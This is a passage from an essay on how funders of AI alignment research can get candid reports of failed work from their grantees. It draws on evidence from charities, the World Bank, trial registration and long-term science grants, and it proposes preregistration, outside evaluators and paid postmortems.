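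Researchers also disagree about which tests of an alignment method matter. The Canadian reviewers could compare a trial's reported main outcome with the one its investigators had chosen beforehand. An alignment team that changes its measure partway through may have found a better one, or may be looking for a test its method can pass. Redwood's injury filter project, for example, could look like a modest success or a failure, depending on whether a reader looked first at the results for deliberate attacks or for ordinary text.

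The research on drug companies applies most directly to alignment funders with a commercial interest. For example, a grantee of the OpenAI Foundation who found that OpenAI's models were unsafe could reduce the value of the foundation's main asset. The drug research doesn't show that the foundation would favour good news, but readers have reason to look closely at who funded the work.

Coefficient Giving has no such asset at stake, but it does care about some results. It funds AI safety work because it thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A grantee might find it easier to report that a method failed because alignment is hard than that the danger was exaggerated. A grant investigator who argued for funding a project has some of the same reason to want it to succeed as a minister who backed a policy. The studies of sponsors do not measure how strongly either motive affects grantees.

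The survey of health researchers included few philanthropic funders, so it is weak evidence about whether they suppress results. None of the alignment researchers' public accounts described earlier involves a funder asking someone to withhold a failed experiment. If grantees are withholding failed results, they are probably doing it without being told to, as most of the TESS researchers seem to have done.

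Exaggeration in applications may be a larger problem in alignment research than in the fields Chubb and Watermeyer studied. An applicant may have to explain how a project would make a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can check that for years. Byrne's defence was that experts can tell which claims are implausible, but alignment experts often disagree about whole research agendas. Ronak Mehta of Coordinal would not make up an estimate of risk reduction. An applicant who does so also has more to retract if the project fails.

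An informal check-in lets the funder ask about failures that a grantee would leave out of a written report. PCORI's experience suggests that a grantee who answers honestly may still publish a more flattering account.

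## How candid are charities and aid agencies with those who fund them?

Like an alignment group, a charity that depends on foundation grants usually reports to the people who will decide whether to fund it again. Surveys show that many charity leaders worry about how funders will react to bad news, but the surveys can't measure how much those leaders leave out of their reports. Better evidence comes from the World Bank and Uganda, where outsiders checked what organisations had reported.

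### Why charity leaders hesitate to ask for help

In early 2018 the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US organisation that studies foundations, asked charity chief executives an open-ended question about what made them comfortable or uncomfortable telling funders which parts of their organisation most needed strengthening. Buteau, Loh and Ilegbusi (2018), in *Strengthening Grantees*, sorted the answers into categories, and 18% of the leaders gave an answer in the category "Fear that their organization would be thought of as weak".

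The question was about needs, such as help with fundraising or staffing, not about failed projects. A leader could have the same fear without thinking to mention it, so 18% may be too low even for needs. One leader connected the fear to money. This leader was comfortable with long-standing funders but reluctant to tell newer ones about needs they might see as weaknesses and later hold against the charity.

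The Center surveyed 337 leaders and got answers from 170. All 337 came from a panel that fewer than one in five invited leaders had agreed to join. Leaders who distrust foundations may have been less willing to join a panel run by an organisation that foundations help fund. The typical respondent's charity got only 17% of its revenue from foundation grants, so losing one foundation would hurt it much less than losing Open Philanthropy would have hurt MIRI or Redwood.

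Open Road Alliance, which gives money to projects that run into unexpected obstacles, asked more directly about trouble during a grant. Its director, Winkelstein (2018), in *A Failure to Communicate*, reported the results of a survey of more than 400 foundations and nonprofits:

- Over 60% of funders never asked grantees what could go wrong, whether before, during or after the grant.
- 39% of nonprofits expected a project to hit an obstacle that threatened its impact, but only 13% had asked a funder for extra money to deal with one.
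- 34% of nonprofits believed that asking would hurt their chances of later grants.
- Foundations said they agreed to 94% of such requests.

The last figure is weak evidence that nonprofits worry too much, because they probably ask when they trust the funder and have a good case. Those that kept quiet might have done worse if they had asked. A foundation can also pay for the emergency and then hold it against the nonprofit at renewal, which is what the 34% feared. Funders seem to know about the problem, since 59% of foundations thought their own grantees would be uncomfortable asking. Open Road has a reason to stress the problem, because it exists to provide the missing money.

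Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (2016) reports that in an earlier Open Road survey, 76% of funders did not ask at any point in the proposal process what could go wrong. Part of the apparent improvement in the 2018 survey may come from a change in the question, since the later figure counts only funders who never asked at any stage. More recent figures are hard to find. Open Philanthropy asked about challenges in its check-ins, which put it ahead of most funders in the 2018 survey.

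The Center for Effective Philanthropy's newer surveys concentrate on other subjects. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (2026) mainly covers burnout among chief executives, unpredictable funding and charities' finances. Almeida (2026), in *Foundations Think They Are Helping. 93 Percent of Nonprofits Disagree*, cites another of the Center's reports, *A Sector in Crisis*. Of the foundation leaders surveyed, 93% thought their foundation had been effective at understanding the challenges its grantees faced, but only 54% of nonprofit leaders agreed. Charities may be hiding their difficulties, or foundations may not be asking about them. The 2018 survey supports the second explanation, because 58% of the charity leaders said that few or none of their funders asked about their needs beyond funding.

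### When a warning backfired

Some charities have regretted telling funders about a problem. Candid's *What Grantees Wish Grantmakers Knew*, a short guide from an organisation that collects information about nonprofits, describes a charity that discovered a new technology employee had done the job badly and used pirated software. The charity's leader told an important funder, which then stopped its funding.

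Cases like this seem to be missing from the public record on alignment funding. The account is anonymous and one-sided, and the funder may have had other reasons. It also involves a management problem, which reflects on the charity more than a failed idea would.

The guide's other example is about expected problems rather than a failed project. The head of a financially stable nonprofit wrote to eight long-standing funders to warn them of problems ahead, many of them caused by a change in government contracting. Two replied and opened a discussion. The other six did not, and she learned indirectly that four of them had been talking to each other about her "crisis". Having eight funders protected her less than one might expect, because bad news given to one could reach the others.

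Foundations are guarded about their own failures too. *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018) reports that, of 119 foundation chief executives surveyed, 37% hesitated to share information about failed programmes and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it. *Getting More Transparent about Foundation Results* (Edgington, 2016) discusses an earlier survey in which 46% of foundation leaders called their foundation very or extremely transparent about what had worked, compared with 30% for what had not. Some worried about their grantees' reputations. Edgington thought this was a real concern, because foundations tend to fund the same organisations and might all withdraw if one foundation announced a failure.

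Sánchez-Cuenca (2012) describes the same fear at every level of international aid. Local people hide failures in case they lose next year's aid, field staff worry about head office, charities worry about donors, and donors worry about taxpayers. If this is right, a programme officer who receives a charity's honest report may not pass it on. A grant investigator, who has to justify the grant to senior staff, could likewise hold back an alignment grantee's report.

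### How the World Bank checks its staff's ratings

When a World Bank project ends, the staff responsible write a report on it and rate how well it achieved its objectives. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which works on behalf of the board, then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The group usually works from documents alone, but it evaluates some projects more fully, and the ratings from those evaluations replace the earlier ones. According to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), the group still checks the staff report on every completed project. Alignment funding has no published equivalent of this review process.

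The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) reports that evaluators lowered the ratings staff had given to 34% of projects in the financial years 2012 to 2014. In a random sample of 105 of these projects, weak or missing evidence contributed to 70% of the downgrades. If the sample is typical, evaluators downgraded about 24% of all projects at least partly for lack of evidence, and about 10% purely for other reasons. The 34% figure therefore doesn't show how often staff exaggerated their results, because staff who could not prove that a project had worked were not necessarily hiding a failure.

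The Bank tracks how often its staff and the evaluators disagree on ratings, but this measure can miss a lack of candor. Managers sometimes told staff to propose a lower rating than the team thought right, to avoid a downgrade. The two ratings then matched, even though the staff had not reported what they believed.

Staff also rate projects while they are still running, when an honest warning could help most. *Behind the Mirror* cites a 2014 study by Patricia Geli and others that tested how well these ratings identified projects that evaluators later found unsatisfactory. For comparison, Geli and her colleagues built a simple statistical model from facts about each project that anyone could observe early on.

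| Source of warning | Share of eventual failures identified |
|---|---|
| Staff ratings in the first quarter of a project's life | 3% |
| Staff ratings in the second quarter | 17% |
| Simple model | 40–46% |

A model that predicts many failures may also raise many false alarms, so these figures don't prove that it was better overall. Staff may also have been sincerely optimistic, but the interviews for *Behind the Mirror* suggest that some knew more than they reported. Some team leaders hesitated to raise a warning because it could bring pointed questions and extra work but no extra help. Of 41 people who discussed rewards, 31 said staff were not rewarded for fixing a troubled project or for evaluating one honestly. Prestige came from getting new projects approved, and people described admitting poor performance as "exposing one's dirty laundry".

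These staff were salaried and had no grants up for renewal, but fear for their reputations and careers was apparently enough to make them cautious. More secure funding would therefore probably not remove all of an alignment group's reluctance to report a failure, especially if its researchers expect to look for jobs in the same small field.

Projects could still succeed after staff raised an early warning. *Behind the Mirror* cites another study, by Cevdet Denizer and others, of projects that staff had flagged as a problem in the first half of their life and turned around by the second half. These had an 83% chance of a satisfactory result, compared with 75% for projects that staff had never flagged. The comparison leaves out flagged projects that nobody managed to fix, so it can't show that flagging helped, but it gives team leaders some reason to think that an early admission can end well.

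Independent checking seems to have kept the final ratings more honest. The evaluators did not check staff ratings of the Bank's research and advisory work, 92% of which staff rated satisfactory, and they thought some of those ratings were unrealistically high. But checking also made people defensive. One staff member said that team leaders were not fully candid in their reports because an evaluator might take a line out of context. Of the 74 replies to their reviews that the evaluators examined from Bank departments, 72 disputed the rating and only eight mentioned learning.

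The Bank publishes its final reports, and this seems to have limited what staff wrote in them, as publication did for Lewis Bollard's grantees in farm animal welfare. Interviewees said the reports usually left out internal causes of trouble, such as changes of team leader. The Bank's private-sector arm kept its ratings confidential but had problems with candor too.

### What Ugandan charities said about their openness

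Burger and Owens (2010), in *Promoting Transparency in the NGO Sector*, compared what charities in Uganda said about themselves with what they did. They examined two claims that donors like to hear: that a charity is open about its finances and that it consults the community it serves. They used data on 300 charities and assessments by the people the charities were meant to help. In a working-paper version, they reported that misrepresentation was common.

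Burger and Owens found that charities were less likely to misrepresent their finances if they faced a greater threat of being caught. The desire to keep a good reputation made charities more likely to misrepresent their community consultation. Burger and Owens also found signs that unrealistic demands from donors may discourage openness.

A donor can ask to see a charity's accounts, but may have to visit a village to find out whether the charity consulted the people there. Similarly, alignment funders can ask for an experiment's code and results, but they will find it much harder to check a group's claim that it dropped a method as soon as the evidence suggested the method wouldn't work.

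According to a summary by RESEP, a research group at Stellenbosch University, a later study by Burger, Dang and Owens found that 25% of the Ugandan charities sampled may have provided inaccurate financial information. Charities that the people they served rated more highly tended to report more credibly. The study found no sign that the charities that withheld information were also the ones that gave false information, and it attributed the withholding to limited capacity and skills. *The Governance of Non-governmental Organizations in Uganda* had similarly found that few charities could give a coherent account of their finances. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, particularly if the group is small and has nobody to write one.

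These studies are about openness and accounts, not whether projects worked. They show that some charities will make false claims about themselves when they have a reputation to protect and expect nobody to check. Leaving a failed experiment out of an alignment paper is usually much milder than that.

### Engineers Without Borders Canada's failure reports

In 2008, Engineers Without Borders Canada, a charity that works mainly in Africa, began publishing a yearly report on its failures. The reports consist of short accounts by staff, volunteers and outside partners.

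A contributor to Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2013 EWB Failure Report* described a school computer lab that had cost $50,000 to build but was benefiting nobody in the school or the community a year after the project started. At the time, the contributor did not mention this at board meetings or in the yearly fundraising email to the donors who had paid for the lab. The contributor admitted this only after talking about failure had become more acceptable in the aid world, years after the donors could have used the information. None of the alignment researchers' public accounts contains a similar admission.

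A charity that publishes a failure report every year still chooses which failures to include. Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2017 Failure Report* (2018) lists eight stories, five from the charity's chapters and only one from its business ventures. Readers can't tell whether the ventures had fewer failures or were less willing to describe them. Publishing a failure also doesn't ensure that anyone learns from it. The charity's *2012 EWB Failure Report* (2012) included a story called "Failure to Learn from the Failure Report".

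Engineers Without Borders still received government funding after years of publishing reports on its failures. Global Affairs Canada's *Project profile — Engineers Without Borders* records about $9 million from the Canadian government for a volunteer programme between 2015 and 2020. The reports may have raised or lowered the amount the charity received. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) praised it for disclosing its failures, but noted that GiveWell had not reviewed its work in depth.

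That praise shows how admitting failure can improve a reputation. In 2011 Engineers Without Borders Canada launched AdmittingFailure.com, where other organisations could post their stories. Its managing director, Ashley Good, told ChristianWeek that this was a public way to show the world "that you are a humble, learning organization" (*Website helps organizations learn from past failures*). The first charity to admit failure gets attention because doing so is unusual, but one that did so after everyone else might get only embarrassment.

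Few others seem to have followed with yearly reports. A press article reposted by Global Policy Forum when the website launched said that three charities had promised to share failures there within a week. It also quoted Ian Smillie, an experienced development worker who had contributed to the report, as saying that donors "demand results and punish failure". If most charities agreed with him, they had good reason to wait for others to disclose their failures first.

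An experiment could test whether he was right. A charity could randomly choose half of its donors to receive an appeal that describes a failed project, send the rest an appeal that doesn't, and compare the donations. One unusual charity's continued funding isn't enough evidence, because donors may have kept giving for reasons unrelated to its candor. But even a good experiment would only cover people who give small sums and know little about the work. A grant investigator deciding on $2 million after months of conversations might react very differently.

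### Expert funders and close colleagues

Many of the foundations in these surveys support charities in several fields, and their staff can't be experts in all of them. Alignment funders, by contrast, are often technical experts. An expert is more likely to understand that a good team can run a sensible experiment and get nothing from it, which should make the failure easier to admit. An expert is also more likely to notice that a group has quietly stopped mentioning a method it was excited about a year ago. But an expert can also see more easily when the team was at fault, so a group that made an avoidable mistake has more to fear from an expert than from a generalist.

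Alignment funders and grantees are also often socially close, as Redwood and Open Philanthropy were. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey, charity leaders explaining what made them comfortable telling funders their needs most often mentioned a strong and trusting relationship. An established alignment group may therefore find it easier than most charities do to be honest with its funder in private. A new group, or one far from where the funder's staff live and work, doesn't have that advantage. Closeness can also make some things harder to say. A researcher may be willing to risk a grant but not want to tell a friend at the funder that the project the friend argued for was a mistake.

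The World Bank's experience suggests that expertise and closeness don't guarantee candid reports. The Bank's team leaders worked in the same organisation as the managers who read their ratings, and many of those managers knew the work well, but the warnings still came late. Some staff and managers told the evaluators that they relied more on conversations with colleagues, clients and the agencies running the projects, which they found more useful and believable than the formal reports. An alignment funder may likewise learn most of what it knows about a failed project from conversations.

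## Which funding arrangements have changed what gets reported?

If an alignment funder that hears about most failures in conversation tells its grantees that it accepts failure, they may express different attitudes but still leave failures out of their papers. Researchers in other fields have studied stronger measures, including longer grants, compulsory registration of trials and contracts that require a published report. The studies of registration and publication rules are more relevant to candor because they measured what scientists reported, while the studies of longer grants measured what scientists produced.

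### Manso's case for tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how to pay someone so that they try new methods instead of repeating familiar ones. In his model, an agent works for two periods and in each can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one.

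Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time, and that after one success the new method would have an estimated 75% chance of working again. An agent who starts with the new method keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the conventional method. If q is the new method's initial chance of success, this plan yields an average of 0.5 + 1.25q successes over two periods, compared with 1 from using the conventional method twice. So trying the new method is worthwhile if q is at least 40%, even if the conventional method has a better chance in the first period.

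Ordinary performance pay can discourage people from trying new methods, because it punishes failure with low rewards or dismissal. Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-run success. Under this contract, someone who succeeds and then fails earns less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and can earn less than someone who fails twice. Early success is more likely with the conventional method, so a large reward for it would encourage people to use that method instead of exploring.

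The agent also needs prompt feedback and a long-term commitment from whoever is paying. The threat of dismissal deters shirking but also pushes people towards the conventional method. In a laboratory experiment that Manso cites, pay schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

Manso's contract depends on successes and failures that both sides can see. It is meant to change which methods people try and doesn't address whether they would admit a failure that only they knew about. Still, a grantee who loses little from an early failure has less reason to hide it.

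### Scientists with longer grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested the theory on American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit, chooses scientists rather than projects. It usually supported them for five years at a time and gave those it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The comparison group relied mostly on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pay for specific projects, usually for three to five years, and are hard to renew after a failure.

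In 1980, Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third. He put almost all his NIH-funded effort into it anyway, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He recalled that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time. A grantee who ignored a funder's advice in this way would have an unusually good reason to hide a failure.

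The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints outstanding scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues could not fairly compare them with average ones. They started with 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, then dropped those with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 and 348. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists in factors such as highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age and type of laboratory. They then compared how much each group's output had changed.

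In this comparison, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 97%. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that judged the programme after three years might have seen no benefit. The Howard Hughes scientists also moved further from their earlier topics.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes group also had 35% more flops, which they counted as papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They saw this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but people who publish 39% more papers would probably have more flops anyway. The two percentages also come from different comparisons, and the 35% doesn't measure a change in each scientist's own rate.

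The study measured the scientists' published output and defined a flop as a paper that few people cited, so it can't show whether they disclosed more of the experiments they had abandoned. Howard Hughes asked them to submit only five papers for renewal, out of an average of 29 from the previous five years, so a scientist could easily have left out every disappointment.

The effect on output is also uncertain. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its scientists generous research budgets, but they did not publish more per dollar than NIH grantees. Nintil, a blog that discusses science funding, called the effect "perhaps too good to be true". Azoulay and colleagues were unsure whether the programme would work beyond a small elite.

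Azoulay and colleagues' most useful result for an alignment funder may be about renewals. They checked whether the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which told its scientists to take risks, made renewal decisions consistent with that advice. Better results did not significantly improve a scientist's chance of passing the first review, but they did improve the chance of passing the second. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. An alignment funder could publish the same analysis of its own renewals so that grantees could see how much disappointing results had counted against others.

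### Registering a trial's main outcome

Registering a trial means publicly recording what it will measure, including the main outcome by which to judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH.

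| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

The share of trials with a positive main result fell from 57% to 8%. Registration could explain this if earlier researchers had measured several outcomes and emphasised the most favourable one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) might have looked positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

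Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials used placebos about as often as earlier ones, so they didn't face tougher comparisons. Industry had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Researchers had already studied nearly all of the treatments, so a shortage of promising new drugs probably wasn't the cause.

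Two explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so low success rates are common in such trials, though 8% is even lower.

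All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Another doubt is that researchers on 12 of the 25 later trials can't have registered them before the work began. Kaplan and Irvin's list of start dates shows that these trials got their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry.

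NHLBI is the closest case of a major funder whose rules may have changed what its grantees reported. It adopted registration early, and its grantees then published a long series of disappointing results. Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall in positive results.

Research on commercial trials gives registration some support. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found that among drug trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumped suspiciously at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oostrom (2024) found that psychiatric drugs looked more effective in trials sponsored by their makers. This advantage shrank after 2005, when many journals began to require registration. Other rules and habits were changing in the same years, so Oostrom could not isolate the effect of registration.

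Registering a trial also doesn't ensure that its results are published. Oostrom counted 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and had results for only 23% of them. A US law that took effect later requires many trials to report their results, but according to estimates Oostrom cites, fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone for failing to do so.

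### Promising to publish whatever the result

Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's question and methods before anyone has the results. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the researchers find, as long as they follow the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

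Less selective reporting plausibly explains much of this gap. But researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would produce more negative results without any change in honesty. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but she could not establish the cause either. The evidence on registering a plan without a promise of publication is more mixed, so the promise itself may be important.

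Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme requires grantees by contract to publish in its journal. *A novel approach to sharing all available information from funded health research* (Wright, Williams and colleagues, 2018) put the programme's publication rate at 98%. That may be a little high as an average, because Turner and colleagues found that 98% of projects commissioned after 2002 had published or would, compared with 94% of older ones. *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) cited a rate of only 68% for trials funded by the NIH.

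The British programme both required grantees to publish and guaranteed them a place to do so, so nobody can tell from these figures which mattered more. The figures also don't show how the programme's grantees would have behaved under ordinary contracts. But an alignment funder could copy this arrangement without first persuading any journal. It would need to be faster, since the typical project in Chinnery and colleagues' study took 22 months to publish, and an account of a failed alignment method might be of little use by then.

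Wright and colleagues also wanted accounts of studies that had not gone as planned, because researchers and funders might learn from them. These studies had stopped for reasons including too few volunteers, staffing problems and lack of access to data. An alignment group that ran out of computing power or lost its lead engineer could write a similar account even if it had proved nothing about its method.

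### Longer grants and more funders

AI safety funders already make fairly long grants. FAR.AI and Epoch AI have each had three-year grants from the main funder. MIRI and Redwood each had a year or more of funding left when they admitted their failures, which fits the idea that a long grant gives people time to be frank.

A longer grant also makes the next renewal more valuable. In the earlier worked example, a group with no other source of money lost a fifth of its next grant, on average, by disclosing a failure. That loss is $400,000 if the next grant is $2 million for one year, but $1.2 million if it is $6 million for three years. Long grants may therefore encourage candor in the first year but discourage it in the last.

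Guaranteed funding for a period after a rejection, like the one at Howard Hughes, would reduce the pressure on grantees at the end of a grant. For a group that spends $2 million a year, two extra years at the full rate would cost the funder $4 million for work it no longer wants to support, though it could reduce the amount in the second year. The guarantee also has to cover every group the funder drops, because if the funder decides case by case, a grantee may worry that admitting a failure will lose it the extra money too.

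As discussed earlier, several independent funders would improve a group's outside option. Some AI safety groups, including FAR.AI, already have more than one independent funder, and schemes such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund bring in new evaluators each year. But none of the studies above tested whether adding funders makes grantees more candid.

Having more funders also means more applications. Four investigations like Coefficient Giving's, at about 20 hours each, would take two working weeks of a group's time, not counting any reports. Funders that each pay a quarter of the budget may also know the group less well.

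### Success criteria written in advance

An alignment group could write down its main test, the result that would count as failure and the date by which it expects to know. Suppose it tries a useless method on five independent tasks, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one apparent success is 23%. If one task appeared to succeed and the group had listed all five beforehand, readers could see that the other four had failed.

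This matters more when experiments are cheap to repeat. Vaccaro (2026) lists choices researchers can make in experiments with AI agents, such as which model to use, how to word the instructions and whether to redesign the experiment after seeing the outcome. She proposes a registration template for these experiments and calls on funding agencies to make it standard.

Some researchers have already registered AI safety experiments. Gringras's registered study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used 62,808 observations to test whether six AI models behaved less safely inside different kinds of scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Two of the three scaffolds changed the measured safety rate by less than one percentage point, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points. Reporting only the 7.3-point drop would have been more alarming, but Gringras attributed 40–89% of it to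 the scaffold disrupting the format of the test, not to a real failure of alignment.

Open Philanthropy's investigators privately recorded predictions about grants and scored them at renewal. A funder could help other researchers by publishing such predictions and scores when a grant ends. It could first let the funded group remove anything dangerous or personal.

The writing would take perhaps a day for a simple experiment. The larger drawback is that groups may choose easy goals, particularly if missing one affects their renewal, which would discourage the exploration Manso wanted to encourage. Theoretical researchers also often learn partway through that they were asking the wrong question, so they should be able to change their criteria as long as they keep the old version and explain the change.

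Researchers would have another reason to register their plans if a journal accepted those plans in advance. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a register linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. But in the discussion below *An alignment journal coming soon*, when a reader asked about accepting papers based on their study design, an organiser of the new, philanthropically funded journal replied that this was probably a low priority. The journal would focus on theoretical work, which the organiser expected to suffer less from publication bias.

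That may be right about proofs, though a theorist can also leave out the conjectures that failed. Another reader in the same exchange under *An alignment journal coming soon* suggested registered reports for expensive computing experiments, and mentioned accusations that AI safety researchers pick out the most alarming results. If the accusations are true, the missing "failures" would include experiments in which a model behaved well.

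### Outside evaluators and paid postmortems

The World Bank's independent evaluators made its final ratings more honest, but their reviews also made staff defensive. An alignment funder could go further and give its evaluators no say in renewals. The evaluators would read a group's notes and code, ask what it had abandoned, and publish their findings only after the renewal decision. If they published earlier, the funder could base its decision on the findings, even though the evaluators had no formal say.

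The new journal's organisers expect to pay each reviewer roughly $500–2,000 and consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*. One reviewer would write a public summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses. Authors could withdraw a paper if they couldn't agree with the journal on the summary's wording, so readers might never see the harshest summaries.

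A paper's reviewers see only what its authors submit, and an evaluator looking for abandoned work would need more time than a reviewer. At Omega's rate of about $300,000 per person per year, two weeks of an evaluator's time would cost around $11,500, or 0.6% of a $2 million grant. It may be harder to find specialists who have no grants of their own to protect than to pay them.

Sempere did something like this on a small scale in AI safety, with largely private assessments of Long-Term Future Fund grants. A funder that wants a public review could warn grantees in the grant agreement, so that a frank assessment two years later doesn't surprise them.

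If each postmortem took two weeks, it would cost about $11,500. A hundred of them would cost $1.15 million, about 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety and related work in 2025. General support grants, like those MIRI and Redwood had, already let a group spend the money on postmortems, but small project grants may not.

The timing of payment matters for reporting. Researchers interviewed for *Exploring the perspectives of selectors and collecters of trial outcome data* described colleagues moving to new jobs before they had written up all of a trial's results. A funder could hold back the last part of a grant until it receives the write-up. One funder in Ireland chose to penalise researchers who don't share their trial results instead of rewarding those who do. A penalty costs the funder less, but it may not work on a research group that has already closed.

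The funder should pay for a final report whether or not the project succeeded. A bonus only for failures would reward groups for giving up early or for calling an ambiguous result a failure. Even if the payment were the same either way, some groups would write something vague and collect the money, so someone would have to check that each group described which methods it tried and why it stopped.

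### The case for light reporting

All of these requirements take researchers away from research. If a group of ten people spends 5% of its time on reports and evaluations, it loses half a researcher's time, worth about $150,000 a year at Omega's rate. A small group may lose a larger share, because it has no administrator to do this work.

The Howard Hughes programme shows that scientists can do excellent work with little paperwork. Its renewal review took six weeks and required five papers and a short research proposal, whereas an NIH review took at least three months and usually depended on a long list of accomplishments. This also supports Coefficient Giving's use of informal check-ins.

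But a funder could keep reports short and still learn about abandoned work. It could ask each group for one page listing the methods it had tried, which ones it had dropped and why, then fully evaluate some groups chosen at random. In the earlier example, a group with no other funder did better to disclose a failure once the chance of discovery passed one in five, so evaluating one grant in four would be enough if evaluators always found hidden failures. For 100 grants, this would cost about $290,000.

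The threat of discovery deters concealment only if getting caught has consequences, which seems to conflict with giving evaluators no say in renewals. The funder could resolve this by promising to ignore the evaluators' opinion of the research when deciding on renewal, while reserving the right to turn down a group that had deliberately left a failed method off its page.
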